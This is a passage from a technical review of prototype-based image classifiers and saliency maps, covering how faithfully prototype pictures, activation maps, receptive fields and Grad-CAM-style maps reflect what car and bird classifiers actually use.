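Peng and colleagues conclude that projection is unnecessary because the nearest training example already closely resembles the prototype. For ProtoPNet on cars, the average cosine similarity between the two was 0.95. But ProtoPNet scores patches by distance, and its formula gives a patch at a distance of 1.16 a score of only 0.56, compared with 9.21 for an exact match. Without projection, the panel would show an image that the network scores as a weak match. Jia and colleagues still treat projection as the step that links abstract vectors to examples people can check.

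### What one picture leaves open

The picture for a prototype of the 2007 Audi S4 might show the V8 badge behind the front wheel, along with red paint, a reflection of the sky, the edge of the wheel arch and the gap between wing and door. The prototype's vector might encode any of these or a mixture of them, and the picture would be the same in each case.

*This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Nauta, Jutte and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the same problem using a prototype of a white pelican. The picture shows the bird's head and neck, but a viewer can't tell whether the white neck, the orange of the beak or the shape of the beak matters. People tend to judge similarity by shape, whereas some networks trained on ImageNet rely heavily on texture, so the viewer's guess may well be wrong. Nauta and colleagues add a written explanation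 to each picture, based on how much the score changes when they alter the image's colour, shape or texture.

A prototype's meaning depends on which patches are close to it and which are far away. If red and silver cars with a badge both score high, and red cars without it score low, paint can't be the reason for the high scores. A single picture marks only one point in the feature space, so it doesn't allow this comparison.

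One way to reduce the ambiguity is to keep colour separate within the network, as *LucidPPN* (2024) does. *LucidPPN* can then test the colour part of a prototype on its own, by trying 125 evenly spaced colours and counting how many get a low score. If very few do, the prototype can't depend much on paint. This test separates the effect of paint from that of shape, but it doesn't show which shape matters, such as the badge or the wheel arch.

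### Several images for one prototype

*This Looks Like Those* introduces ProtoConcepts, a method that represents each prototype as a ball in the feature space instead of a single point. All patches inside the ball get the same score, and outside it the score falls with distance from the centre. At the end of training, every training patch inside the ball can serve as a picture of the prototype, so the method needs no projection.

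The ball also caps the score. For any patch inside it, the radius replaces the squared distance in the formula, so with a radius of 0.1 the score can't exceed 2.40. A near-perfect match can then no longer outweigh several good ones, the way the swapped wheel did in the two-car example.

A ball is useful only if it contains some patches, and informative only if those patches have something in common. Training therefore includes one loss term that shrinks the balls and another that pulls several prototypes of the correct class towards each image. The developers remove any ball that ends up empty, because it has no picture. How many remain depends heavily on the starting radius. In an experiment on birds with 202 prototypes, a starting radius of 4.0 left only 61 with pictures and gave an accuracy of 81.5%. A radius of 4.5 left 188, with an accuracy of 85.2%. At 5.0 all 202 had pictures, but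 a larger ball is more likely to mix unrelated features.

On cars, ProtoConcepts is about as accurate as the networks it modifies, or slightly more so:

| Modified network | Backbone | Original accuracy | Accuracy with ProtoConcepts | Prototypes before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPool | ResNet-34 | 89.3% | 89.4% | 195, 150 |
| ProtoPool | DenseNet-121 | 86.4% | 87.1% | 195, 194 |
| ProtoPNet | DenseNet-121 | 86.8% | 88.4% | 1,960, 1,941 |

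The plain DenseNet-121 reaches 89.7%, so part of the gap remains.

ProtoPool had matched the front of a 2012 BMW X3 with the front of an Audi. The car examples for ProtoConcepts include the same BMW, and the images for the corresponding prototype suggest that it responds to BMW's kidney-shaped grille. Another prototype matches the wheel of an Audi TT RS with the wheels of several other Audis. These examples are easier to interpret than single pictures, but they come from a newly trained network with different prototypes, so they don't show why the original ProtoPool matched the BMW with the Audi.

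Several images can also correct the impression given by a single image. A ProtoPNet panel for a male ruby-throated hummingbird shows a red throat, which a birdwatcher would look for. The ProtoConcepts images show throats with red or grey in them, and what they share seems to be the change from a grey head to a white breast. Sometimes the images have no clear theme. One prototype for the yellow-headed blackbird includes a bird with red and white stripes, and *This Looks Like Those* suggests that an analyst might reasonably distrust it. The paper also finds that sharing prototypes between classes tends to make them less clear.

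For cars, however, sharing has an advantage. All 2007 S4s have the same badge, wheel arch and door gap, so more pictures of that car can rule out paint and reflections but can't separate the badge from the bodywork around it. That requires pictures of other models, such as an Audi with the same badge on a different body.

A user study tested whether the additional images help people. Participants saw ten test images, each with explanations for the network's two most probable classes. Without seeing the probabilities, they had to work out which class the network had chosen. They were right 51.5% of the time with ProtoPNet's single pictures, which is statistically no better than guessing, and 62.1% of the time with ProtoConcepts, which shows several images per prototype. The difference is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.003). It is unclear from the study's description whether the test images showed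 birds or cars.

### Galleries of the nearest images

Developers can also show several images for a prototype without changing the network. They run a collection of photographs through it and display the patches that score highest for that prototype. Chen and colleagues did this for ProtoPNet's bird prototypes. The highest-scoring patches for one prototype were all heads of black-footed albatrosses, and those for another were all yellow stripes on the wings of golden-winged warblers. Chen and colleagues found that a prototype's highest-scoring patches usually show the same feature and mostly come from the prototype's own class. When the patches came from a mix of classes, the prototype usually represented background, so they used the mix as a signal for removing the prototype.

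PIP-Net has no projection step and relies on such a gallery, typically of the ten highest-scoring patches. The network in *Beyond Patches* (2025) also shows several training examples for each feature it has found, and one of its car galleries groups what the paper calls "cargo" attributes. A person chose that label to summarize the pictures, and another viewer might choose a different one.

A gallery can also show that a prototype has no single meaning. Michalski and colleagues looked for PIP-Net prototypes whose top patches fall into two separate groups, such as bird heads and bird wings. Their program connects patches with similar feature vectors, finds groups whose patches all resemble one another, and ranks the prototypes by how different their groups are. Eighteen people examined the ten highest-ranked car prototypes and judged them inconsistent 86.1% of the time. When they sorted the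 patches into two concepts, they agreed with one another 87% of the time.

The 86.1% is weak evidence of how common such prototypes are, because the program had picked the ten worst candidates. It does show that the same prototype can give high scores to visibly different car parts. A panel with one picture would show only one of the two groups, and a viewer would have no reason to suspect the other.

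Pictures made from the highest-scoring patches show a prototype at its clearest, but in a typical classification the match may be much weaker and may have a different cause. *Part-Set Prototypes for Explainable Mountain Gazelles Sex Classification* (2026) addresses part of this problem by showing the 20 test images that activate each prototype most, alongside its weights for male and female and the number of test images in which it contributed more than any other prototype. The images showed that some prototypes represented the animals' habitat, and the counts showed that these were rarely the main contributors. Removing these prototypes and refitting the last layer changed the accuracy only from 87.9% to 88.2%. Nobody appears to have published such counts for cars.

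### A bird classifier with car prototypes

If prototype pictures show what a network relies on, replacing them with pictures of something unrelated should ruin its accuracy. Baniecki and Biecek (2025) tested this on ProtoViT in *Birds look like cars*. They trained it to recognise 200 bird species, replaced its prototypes with features from Stanford Cars photographs, and then tuned the network again on birds. They did the same with photographs of 13 bird species that the network had not learned to classify. The table gives the accuracy on birds for three backbones. In the "simple swap" column, car photographs simply replaced bird photographs at the projection step.

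| Backbone | Bird prototypes | Cars, simple swap | Cars, selected and tuned | Other birds, selected and tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 68.6% | 77.8% | 79.7% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 77.1% | 83.6% | 84.2% |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 74.5% | 85.7% | 85.6% |

With the CaiT backbone, the network's accuracy fell by only 1.5 percentage points when its bird prototypes were replaced with car parts, and car parts worked as well as parts of unfamiliar birds. With the smallest backbone, accuracy fell by 6.7 points. In one explanation, the network identifies a least auklet mainly because the bird's eye resembles a headlamp, with a score of 3.23 out of 4. In others, it matches blue plumage with blue paintwork and black wings with black bodywork.

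The result is less strange given that the last layer needs only scores that differ between species. A network can tell species apart by their distances from almost any varied set of reference points, much as a surveyor can work out a position from the distances to landmarks of any kind. In this experiment, projection still guarantees that every prototype comes from the photograph displayed, even though that photograph shows a car.

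Baniecki and Biecek had full access to the network and manipulated it deliberately. In normal training, ProtoViT takes each prototype from its own class, so a bird classifier shows birds and a prototype of the 2012 S4 shows a 2012 S4. The simple swap lowered accuracy by 9 to 16 points, and accuracy recovered only after they chose the car patches more carefully and did further tuning. They chose patches that the network already scored as similar to the old prototypes, so the new vectors probably preserved much of what the old ones had encoded. They didn't test a car classifier with bird prototypes, but they expect the result to hold for other pairs of datasets. This particular manipulation doesn't work on networks without projection, such as PIP-Net.

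These limits weaken the case against ordinary prototype networks, but the closeness of the vectors is also a reason to doubt the pictures. Two patches can be near enough in feature space for one to replace the other with little loss of accuracy, even though one shows an eye and the other a headlamp. High accuracy is therefore no evidence that the pictures show what the network responds to. A viewer would notice a car in a bird panel, at least if the crops were large enough, but would find it much harder to notice that the network had matched two Audi doors because of a reflection.

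Baniecki and Biecek go further and conclude that prototype networks are "at most explainable, but uninterpretable". Besides ProtoViT, they manipulated PIP-Nets for medical images so that a small mark in a corner changed the answer, and they could keep the mark out of the explanation. However, deliberate attacks on two types of network don't establish the conclusion for all prototype networks. They accept that prototypes are useful for visualising a network and questioning its reasoning, but see no reason to trust these networks more than ordinary ones in high-stakes decisions. Nobody seems to have published a direct reply.

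## Whether the activation map marks the right pixels

The explanation panel uses the activation map both to mark the region of the new photograph that matched the prototype and to choose which crop of the training image to show as the prototype's picture. If the map is wrong, the panel may show two regions that had little to do with the similarity score.

### From 49 scores to a coloured photograph

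The activation map is a 7 by 7 grid of 49 scores, while the photograph has 224 by 224, or 50,176, pixels. Chen and colleagues enlarge the grid to the size of the photograph with cubic interpolation, which fits smooth curves through neighbouring scores to fill in the values between them. They then take the top 5% of the enlarged values, about 2,500 pixels, and draw the smallest rectangle that contains them all. ProtoPool and PIP-Net use the same kind of enlargement, according to Schlinge and colleagues. ProtoTree sets every score except the highest to zero before enlarging, so its map has a single spot.

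The smooth shading makes the map look more detailed than it is. The centres of two neighbouring grid squares are about 30 pixels apart, and the colours of the pixels between them depend only on the nearby scores, not on what the photograph shows there. If the red fades exactly at the edge of a headlamp, that is a coincidence. *An Overview of Prototype Formulations for Interpretable Deep Learning* describes any such gradient as a likely artefact of the enlargement.

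The size of the box can also mislead. The box always contains at least 5% of the photograph, however weak the match, because the threshold is relative to the map's own values. It can also be much larger. If a car photographed from behind has two tail lamps that match a prototype almost equally well, the top 5% forms two spots, one on each side. The smallest rectangle around both also contains the boot lid, the badge and the number plate, even though the network used the score of only one lamp.

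### How much of the photograph one score depends on

Enlarging the grid assumes that each score describes the part of the photograph in the same position. In a convolutional backbone, each score depends on a region called its receptive field, which is roughly centred on that position but is far larger than one grid square.

A filter in the first layer typically covers 3 by 3 pixels. A second filter of that size, applied to the output of the first, depends on 5 by 5 pixels. Pooling layers speed up this growth because each one halves the grid's width and height, so a step of one grid position spans twice as many pixels. VGG16, an older and fairly simple backbone, has 13 layers of 3 by 3 filters and five pooling layers. After the last of these layers, each position in the 7 by 7 grid has a receptive field 212 pixels wide. For the central position, that is 90% of the photograph. Positions near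 the edge depend on less because part of their field falls outside the picture. The share is about 30% for a corner position and averages 52.5% across the grid.

Deeper backbones have larger receptive fields. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* reports that for most backbones in earlier prototype networks, the average receptive field covers 100% of the image, so every score can depend on every pixel. The lowest average was about 70%, for VGG19. ProtoPNet's code calculates the receptive fields but never uses them to draw the activation map.

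The same paper points out that the classification doesn't guarantee that the map is right. If someone swapped the rows and columns of the grid, the 49 scores, their maximum and the chosen car model would stay the same. But if a lamp were at the lower left of the image, the map would show its score at the upper right.

Real backbones do not scramble the grid like this, and a large receptive field only shows which pixels *can* affect a score. Pixels near the centre of the field usually have much more influence than those at its edge, so the enlarged map could still be a reasonable approximation. Testing this requires changing pixels and measuring how the score changes.

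### Deleting the pixels that the map marks

In *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) test whether the map marks the right pixels in images of cars and birds. They find the grid position where a prototype matches best, then mask the pixels that the map ranks highest, from 0.1% to 2% of the photograph in steps of 0.1%. After each step, they recompute the similarity score at the same grid position. If the map marks the pixels that produced the score, the score should fall quickly. They stop at 2%, which is about 1,000 pixels or one grid square, because networks can behave unpredictably on heavily damaged images.

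The result is a curve showing the share of the score that remains after each deletion, and the area under it summarises how well the map marks the right pixels. On Xu-Darme and colleagues' scale, an area of 200 means that deletion had no effect, and lower values are better. Dividing the area by 200 gives the average share of the score that remained over the range of deletions.

They compared enlargement with two methods that trace the score back through the backbone to the pixels. Unlike enlargement, both methods account for the backbone's structure and weights, though the saliency maps they produce have their own weaknesses.

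#### SmoothGrad

One of the two methods uses gradients. The gradient of the similarity score at a pixel is the rate at which the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Maps of plain gradients tend to be noisy. *SmoothGrad* (2017) reduces the noise by adding random noise to the photograph several times, computing a gradient map for each noisy copy, and averaging the maps:

average map = (1/n) × Σ gradient of the score at (x + noise)

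where x is the photograph and n the number of copies. An influence that appears in one copy and reverses in the next cancels out, while a consistent one remains. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), a review, gives the usual amount of noise as 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values. Xu-Darme and colleagues used 20% and ten copies. They also multiplied each gradient by the pixel's own value, ignored whether the result was positive or negative, and blurred the map slightly to remove isolated dots.

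#### Prototype Relevance Propagation

The other method comes from Gautam, Höhne and colleagues (2021), in *This looks more like that*. Prototype Relevance Propagation, or PRP, starts with the similarity score and distributes it backwards, one layer at a time, until every pixel has a share. It adapts an older method for ordinary classifiers by adding a rule for the layer that computes the similarity. In the basic rule for the other layers, a unit j passes its relevance R to the units that feed it in proportion to their contributions:

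share of unit i = (contribution of i to j / total input of j) × R

If a unit has a relevance of 6 and receives 2 from one unit and 1 from another, it passes 4 back to the first and 2 to the second. The shares add up to 6, so in principle the total relevance stays the same all the way back to the pixels.

Gautam and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a ProtoPNet trained on photographs that include horses. Some of the horse photographs have a photographer's watermark in a lower corner. For one horse prototype, the enlarged map marks that corner, which contains both grass and text, so a viewer can't tell which the network used. PRP puts most of the relevance on the text. A car network could learn a dealer's watermark in the same way, and an enlarged map might show only a patch of colour over the watermark, the bumper and the road.

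#### The results

This table gives the areas under the deletion curve for both methods and for enlargement. For the test photographs, Xu-Darme and colleagues used ProtoPNet's ten best-matching patches and the patches that ProtoTree counted as matches. All networks have a ResNet-50 backbone unless the table gives another.

| Network and data | Prototype images: enlargement | SmoothGrad | PRP | Test photographs: enlargement | SmoothGrad | PRP |
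|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, cars | 91 | 68 | 61 | 176 | 141 | 136 |
| ProtoTree, cars | 192 | 175 | 150 | 181 | 168 | 142 |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 78 | 74 | 62 | 142 | 132 | 121 |
| ProtoPNet with VGG19, birds | 82 | 74 | 77 | 148 | 136 | 139 |
| ProtoTree, birds | 196 | 181 | 153 | 190 | 164 | 130 |

Enlargement did worst in every case. For ProtoPNet on cars, deleting the pixels it marked left an average of 88% of the similarity score on test photographs, compared with 68% for PRP. PRP is clearly better, but the 1,000 pixels it ranks highest still account for a limited part of the score. The differences are smaller for ProtoPNet on birds, where Xu-Darme and colleagues had cropped the photographs to the bounding boxes. When the bird fills most of the frame, even a poor map is likely to mark some important pixels.

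ProtoPNet's values are much lower for prototype images than for test photographs, probably in part because of its similarity formula. The score falls most steeply near a perfect match, and after projection every prototype matches its own training image perfectly. ProtoTree's formula has no such steep peak, and its values are slightly higher for prototype images than for test photographs. The table is therefore more useful for comparing maps from the same network than for comparing networks.

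The test may also favour SmoothGrad and PRP. Both pick out individual pixels that the score is sensitive to, whereas an enlarged map can mark only a compact area, where many pixels may matter little. The car ProtoPNet in this experiment was also 71.4% accurate, well below the 86% to 90% that other groups report, so its maps may not be typical of a well-trained network.

A test in the opposite direction gave a mixed result for PRP. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* starts with an image of random pixels and restores the original ones in the order of the map until the similarity score returns to its original value. In a bird network that used the early layers of a ResNet-18, this took 25.4% of the pixels with PRP and 96.8% with enlargement. With a larger part of a ResNet-50, it took all the pixels with PRP and 97.8% with enlargement, and the score rose more slowly with PRP. On this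 evidence, PRP is usually the better choice, but its advantage depends on the backbone. Schlinge and colleagues chose it for their evaluation partly because of the deletion results.

#### Background that was not the reason

Poor maps can make a network look worse than it is. Xu-Darme and colleagues used object masks, which only the bird dataset has, to check whether the 2% of pixels that each method ranked highest were on the bird. They counted a prototype as background if less than 5% of these pixels were on the bird. With enlargement, 35.4% of ProtoTree's prototypes seemed to show background such as branches or sky, compared with 8.7% with SmoothGrad and 0.5% (a single prototype) with PRP. For the matching patches in test photographs, the figures were 51.9%, 14.5% and 0.5%.

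In the watermark example, the coarse map made the opposite error and hid a real problem. Users therefore can't conclude that the network relies on the road when they see a prototype on the road beside an Audi, and the network may be relying on a watermark even when the box is around the bumper.

In a ProtoPNet with a VGG19 backbone, PRP reduced the share of background prototypes only from 15.4% to 10%, which suggests that this network did use some background. The 0.5% for ProtoTree also calls for some caution. Deleting the pixels that PRP ranked highest left an average of 77% of the score for those prototypes, so much of what produced the score lay outside the 2% that the check examined. When Xu-Darme and colleagues deleted up to 10% of the image, the score fell below a fifth of its original value only at around 7%.

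### Changing the pixels outside the box

A box around a headlamp suggests that the rest of the photograph did not matter for the match. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*. For each test photograph, they took the prototype with the highest score and drew a box around the top 10% of its enlarged activation map, twice the usual share. An algorithm then changed the pixels outside the box in 40 small steps, each chosen to lower the prototype's score as much as possible. If the score depended only on the pixels in the box, it would not change.

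They measure four effects:

- the change in location, which is 1 minus the overlap of the old and new boxes divided by the total area they cover together
- the percentage by which the prototype's score falls
- the change in rank, which is the number of additional prototypes from other classes that now score higher than this one
- the drop in classification accuracy, in percentage points

For a ProtoPNet trained on cars, the pixels that the panel would have shown as the reason for the match were left unchanged, yet the score fell by an average of 28.4%, and about six prototypes of other car models overtook the original one. The location changed by 35.3%, as much as if one of two equal boxes had moved sideways by about a fifth of its width. Accuracy dropped from 88.1% to 78.1%.

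The figures describe a worst case, because the algorithm searches for the most damaging pattern. Ordinary changes to a street or a sky would probably have far less effect, and even after a drop of 28.4%, most of the score remained. The test does show that the score depends on pixels outside the box, and large receptive fields seem to be part of the cause. In the same test on birds, the score of a ProtoPNet fell by 23.7% with a ResNet-34 backbone but by only 7.0% with VGG16, which has smaller receptive fields.

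TesNet did much better than ProtoPNet, with its score on cars falling by 1.8%. Sacha and colleagues retrained it on birds without its special loss terms and found little change, so they attribute the better result to its similarity measure. That measure lacks the steep peak of ProtoPNet's formula, so some of TesNet's advantage may reflect how the scores are scaled. Its accuracy on cars still dropped from 91.8% to 86.6%, which shows that pixels outside the box affected its decisions.

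#### Training the network to rely on the box

Sacha and colleagues also propose a two-part fix. First, the network processes each training photograph twice, once whole and once with everything blacked out except the 10% of the image that most activates a randomly chosen prototype of the correct class. A new loss term penalises any difference between the prototype's two activation maps. The second pass makes training take about 40% longer. Second, half of the training photographs have between one and six random rectangles covered with grey or noise, so the network has to classify them with parts of the scene hidden.

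| ProtoPNet on cars | Change in location | Fall in score | Change in rank | Accuracy before the attack | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 35.3% | 28.4% | 6.4 | 88.1% | 78.1% |
| Random rectangles only | 35.2% | 28.3% | 6.6 | 88.1% | 77.8% |
| New loss term only | 21.8% | 1.7% | 8.4 | 88.7% | 78.5% |
| Both | 12.5% | 1.3% | 1.2 | 88.0% | 86.4% |

The random rectangles alone made no difference. The loss term alone kept the chosen prototype's score stable, but accuracy after the attack did not improve, probably because pixels outside the box could still raise the scores of other prototypes. Only the combination kept both the scores and the decisions stable, and it barely reduced accuracy on unaltered photographs. The repair works better on some networks than on others. On birds, it only reduced ProtoPool's change in location from 31.8% to 30.0%.

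The repaired network has the same receptive fields as before. It has learned to make little use of distant pixels under its training conditions, but its structure still allows it to use them.

### Limiting the receptive field

PixPNet, the network in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, uses only the earlier layers of a backbone, or a backbone with fewer layers, so that each grid position depends on a smaller part of the photograph. An algorithm traces the network's connections to calculate the exact receptive field of each position. The panel then shows the whole receptive field of the best-matching position instead of an enlarged grid square. In the heat map, each pixel takes the highest score among the positions whose receptive fields include it.

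Pixels outside the marked region therefore cannot have affected the score. The price is lower accuracy, because later layers combine information from larger areas and produce more useful features. These are the results on Stanford Cars, with the width of a square that has the same area as the average field:

| Backbone | Average receptive field | Equivalent square | Accuracy on cars |
|---|---|---|---|
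| VGG19 | 70.4% | 188 pixels wide | 86.44% |
| VGG16 | 52.5% | 162 pixels wide | 84.94% |
| VGG13 | 33.5% | 130 pixels wide | 81.72% |
| VGG16 up to the fourth pooling layer | 15.8% | 89 pixels wide | 80.05% |

The paper lists ProtoPNet with VGG19 at 87.4%, about seven percentage points above PixPNet with the smallest receptive field. The receptive field may account for only part of that gap, since ProtoPNet had the advantage of using cropped photographs. ProtoPNet's published code also uses test-set accuracy to influence training, whereas PixPNet uses a separate set of images for that purpose.

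Even the smallest average receptive field in the table covers three times the area of the usual 5%. If the car fills the frame, a field that size could contain a headlamp, part of the grille and part of the bumper, and PixPNet does not determine which of them produced the match. A field of 70.4% covers most of the photograph. The paper describes PixPNet as the only network of its kind that truly localises to parts of an image, but its most accurate version for birds has an average receptive field of 100%, so that version does not narrow the match to any part of the image.

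*ProtoMask* (2025) ties each prototype to a region that a segmentation program has outlined, such as a bird's head, so an inaccurate activation map is less likely to mislead. But some outlines cover a large part of the object, and one prototype may come to represent several different regions.

### Keeping parts separate in a vision transformer

Cutting off the later layers does not help with vision transformers, because a step called self-attention updates the vector of each small square of the photograph with information from all the others. Even after one such step, the vector of a square showing a headlamp can contain information about the wheels or the background.

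In *Keeping Parts Honest*, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) measured how much existing networks depend on this exchange. They ran each region that a network's explanation refers to through the transformer without the squares from the rest of the photograph. They tested each network first with its original weights and then after retraining its last layers under the same restriction. The table gives the accuracy on cars.

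| Network | Original | Regions processed alone | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet with a transformer backbone | 90.8% | 42.8% | 60.0% |
| ProtoPFormer | 90.8% | 40.4% | 52.0% |
| ProtoViT | 90.2% | 0.6% | 21.4% |
| Network of Zhu and colleagues | 94.2% | 1.9% | 21.9% |
| PDiscoFormer | 85.6% | 30.8% | 88.1% |

Random guessing among 196 classes would be right 0.5% of the time, so ProtoViT lost nearly all its accuracy. Part of each initial drop occurred because the networks had never processed isolated regions before. Accuracy after retraining is a fairer measure of what the regions contain, and for most of the networks it remained far below the original. PDiscoFormer, which divides every object into a fixed set of parts, ended up more accurate than it was originally. The size of the regions also matters. On birds, ProtoViT recovered to 44.8% when Tomczyk and colleagues gave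 it larger parts from their own method.

They also covered parts of the birds in photographs with a uniform colour and measured how much evidence the networks still assigned to those parts. ProtoPNet kept 83.7% of the original evidence, and ProtoViT kept 82.5%. A panel for such a network could show a high score for a wing that was no longer in the picture.

#### A graph of isolated parts

Tomczyk and colleagues designed IsoPartFormer to prevent this. It first separates the object from the background and divides it into six parts, such as the head or a wing of a bird, without using part labels. It bases the division on features from DINOv2, and finer subdivisions help to place the borders consistently across photographs. The transformer then processes the squares of each part separately, with their positions measured from the centre of the part, so the vector for one part contains nothing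 about the appearance of the others.

Some information depends on two parts together, for example whether a certain headlamp appears with a certain grille. IsoPartFormer handles this with a separate vector for each of the 15 pairs. The network mixes information from the two parts only in the last layers, and only in the pair's vector. For each class, it compares every part vector and every pair vector with its own learned prototype. The class score is exactly the sum of the results, and the panel attributes a pair's contribution to the pair, not to either part.

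On cars, IsoPartFormer reaches 93.3% accuracy, compared with 95.0% for the same network with unrestricted attention. With a smaller backbone, the figures are 92.8% and 94.7%. Restricting attention therefore lowers accuracy by slightly less than two percentage points. PixPNet loses far more with small receptive fields, but IsoPartFormer has a much more powerful backbone. IsoPartFormer is still a little less accurate than the unrestricted network of Zhu and colleagues, which reaches 94.2%.

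The benefits for the explanation have been clearest on birds. Replacing a part with a uniform colour left only 5.9% of its evidence, which came from the coloured area itself. Across 200 test photographs, the contribution that the explanation gave to each part had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the actual effect of removing it, where 1 means identical rankings. The best of the other networks reached 0.34.

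The guarantee takes the division into parts as given. DINOv2 is itself a transformer and computes its features from the wider photograph, so pixels outside a part can affect its border. Each part's weight also depends on its share of the object's area. These effects seem small. When Tomczyk and colleagues replaced one part with the same part from another class, the contributions of the other parts changed by at most 0.044. The coarse division of a car into six parts is a larger limit for the two Audis, because the tail lamps and the rear bumper may share a single contribution.

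## What saliency maps can and cannot show

An ordinary classifier has no prototypes, so its explanation is often only a saliency map. Critics have found several faults in these maps, and prototype images fix some of them better than others.

### Three common ways to draw a map

The plain gradient works directly on the pixels. If S is the class score for "Audi S4 sedan, 2012" and x is the value of one pixel, then

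map at the pixel = ∂S/∂x

SmoothGrad averages gradients of the class score with respect to each pixel's brightness. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the gradient at a pixel is 3, brightening that pixel by 0.01 raises the class score by about 0.03. This estimate holds only for small changes. Many programs drop the gradient's sign before colouring the map, so the viewer can't see whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score.

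A class activation map, or CAM, uses the latent patches instead. Many classifiers average their latent patches and then multiply the average by one weight vector per class. Multiplying first gives a separate value for each grid position p:

map at p = Σ wₖ × Aₖ(p)

where Aₖ(p) is the k-th number in the latent patch at p, and wₖ is the weight of that number for the class. The average of these values over the grid is the class score, apart from a constant.

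Grad-CAM extends the idea to networks with other final layers. It replaces the weights with gradients:

map at p = max(0, Σ αₖ × Aₖ(p)), where αₖ is the average of ∂S/∂Aₖ over all grid positions

In a classifier that allows a CAM and has a 7 by 7 grid, each of these gradients equals wₖ/49. Grad-CAM then gives the CAM divided by 49, with negative values set to zero. Both maps start from a coarse grid, so enlarging them causes the same errors as enlarging a prototype's activation map.

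### The right place without the reason

If a Grad-CAM map for the 2012 Audi is red over the grille, the network may have responded to the outline of the frame, the spacing of the bars, the chrome or a reflection. The map would look the same in each case. It also doesn't show why the grille indicates a 2012 model rather than a 2007 one.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that saliency maps in general don't tell the user how a classifier uses the parts of an image they highlight. Rudin, who co-wrote the ProtoPNet paper, accepts that a map can help to show which parts the classifier doesn't use.

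Rudin also argues that no post-hoc explanation can be completely faithful, because a completely faithful one would equal the model and could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and users can't tell which cases those are. This is a strong argument against explaining a classifier with a second, simpler model that imitates it, but a weaker one against the maps described above. A gradient is an exact property of the network, and the values of a CAM add up to the class score much as ProtoPNet's contributions do. Rudin calls ProtoPNet's explanations the actual computations of the model, and a CAM would meet that standard too, but it contains little information.

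Defenders of saliency maps can reply that the location is useful by itself and that they can test it. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) reports such a test for a network that recognises hand signs. Deleting pixels from 200 images gave an area under the curve for the probability of the predicted sign of 0.081 in Grad-CAM order and 0.211 in random order, where lower is better. Restoring pixels to a blurred image gave 0.888 and 0.605, where higher is better. The marked region clearly mattered to the network, but random order is a weak baseline because deleting scattered pixels can leave a hand recognisable for longer than deleting one solid area.

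These scores also depend on how researchers set up the test. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, lists the size of the deleted pieces, what replaces them, and whether the test follows the predicted class or the correct one. *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026) measures faithfulness separately from the overlap between a map and labelled parts, on the grounds that no single number captures both. Better classifiers won't necessarily produce better maps. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) reports that maps from larger networks are not consistently better at locating the relevant object.

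Prototype images partly overcome this limitation, since a crop of a 2012 grille beside the marked region shows what the network compared the region with. The reader still can't tell which property made the two vectors similar, as was the case with the V8 badge and the paint around it.

### Maps for two classes can look alike

Rudin shows two saliency maps for one photograph of a dog, one with the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other with the evidence for "transverse flute". They look essentially the same. A viewer who sees only the husky map would find it convincing, although it is no more specific to huskies than to flutes. Rudin therefore objects to publishing maps only for the correct class. One photograph doesn't show how often this happens, but it could plausibly happen with similar classes.

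Take two latent patches from a photograph of a 2012 Audi, one on the grille and one on the door, with two numbers each. These numbers are invented:

| Position | Latent patch | CAM for 2012, weights (2, 1) | CAM for 2007, weights (1.5, 1.5) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grille | (4, 1) | 9 | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| Door | (2, 2) | 6 | 6 | 0 |

Both maps are strongest on the grille and weaker on the door. Programs usually scale each map to its own maximum, so the grille would be the same bright red in both. But of the two positions, only the grille favours 2012.

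Subtracting one class's CAM from the other's shows how much each part of the image favors one class over the other. Here, the difference would mark only the grille. For two model years of the same car, this is far more informative than either map alone, but it still doesn't identify which property of the grille the classifier uses.

ProtoPNet gives each class its own prototypes, so the panels for the two model years would contain different pictures. The activation maps could still cover the same grille in both panels, with high scores in each. Prototype images make the two explanations easier to tell apart, but the viewer still needs both class totals. In ProtoPool, classes share prototypes, so even the pictures could be the same.

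### Scrambling the network

If a saliency map explains what a network has learned, destroying that learning should change the map. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) turned this idea into two tests.

One test in "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" replaced the weights of a trained network with random values, starting at the last layer and working back towards the pixels, and redrew the map after each step. The networks tested included Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. The plain gradient map changed, and the paper reported that the Grad-CAM map changed too. The map from Guided Backprop, which discards negative values as the gradient passes back through the layers to produce crisp, attractive pictures, did not change. Neither did the map from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies those pictures by a Grad-CAM map. Both resembled the output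 of an edge detector, a program that marks outlines without using any trained network.

The other test used randomly scrambled training labels. Networks trained on these labels memorised them with more than 95% accuracy but did no better than chance on new images. Their plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps differed substantially from those of a network trained on the correct labels. The Guided Backprop maps also changed visibly, but they still marked parts of the image that a viewer would find plausible.

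Some results depended on the measure used to compare the maps. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the photograph and multiplies the sum by the difference between the two images. The outline of a bird was still visible in its maps after several steps of scrambling, but the signs of the values changed so much that the rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost at once. Grad-CAM had the opposite problem on Inception v3, where its scores on SSIM, a common measure of visual similarity, were close to those of the two methods that failed.

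#### The dispute over the test

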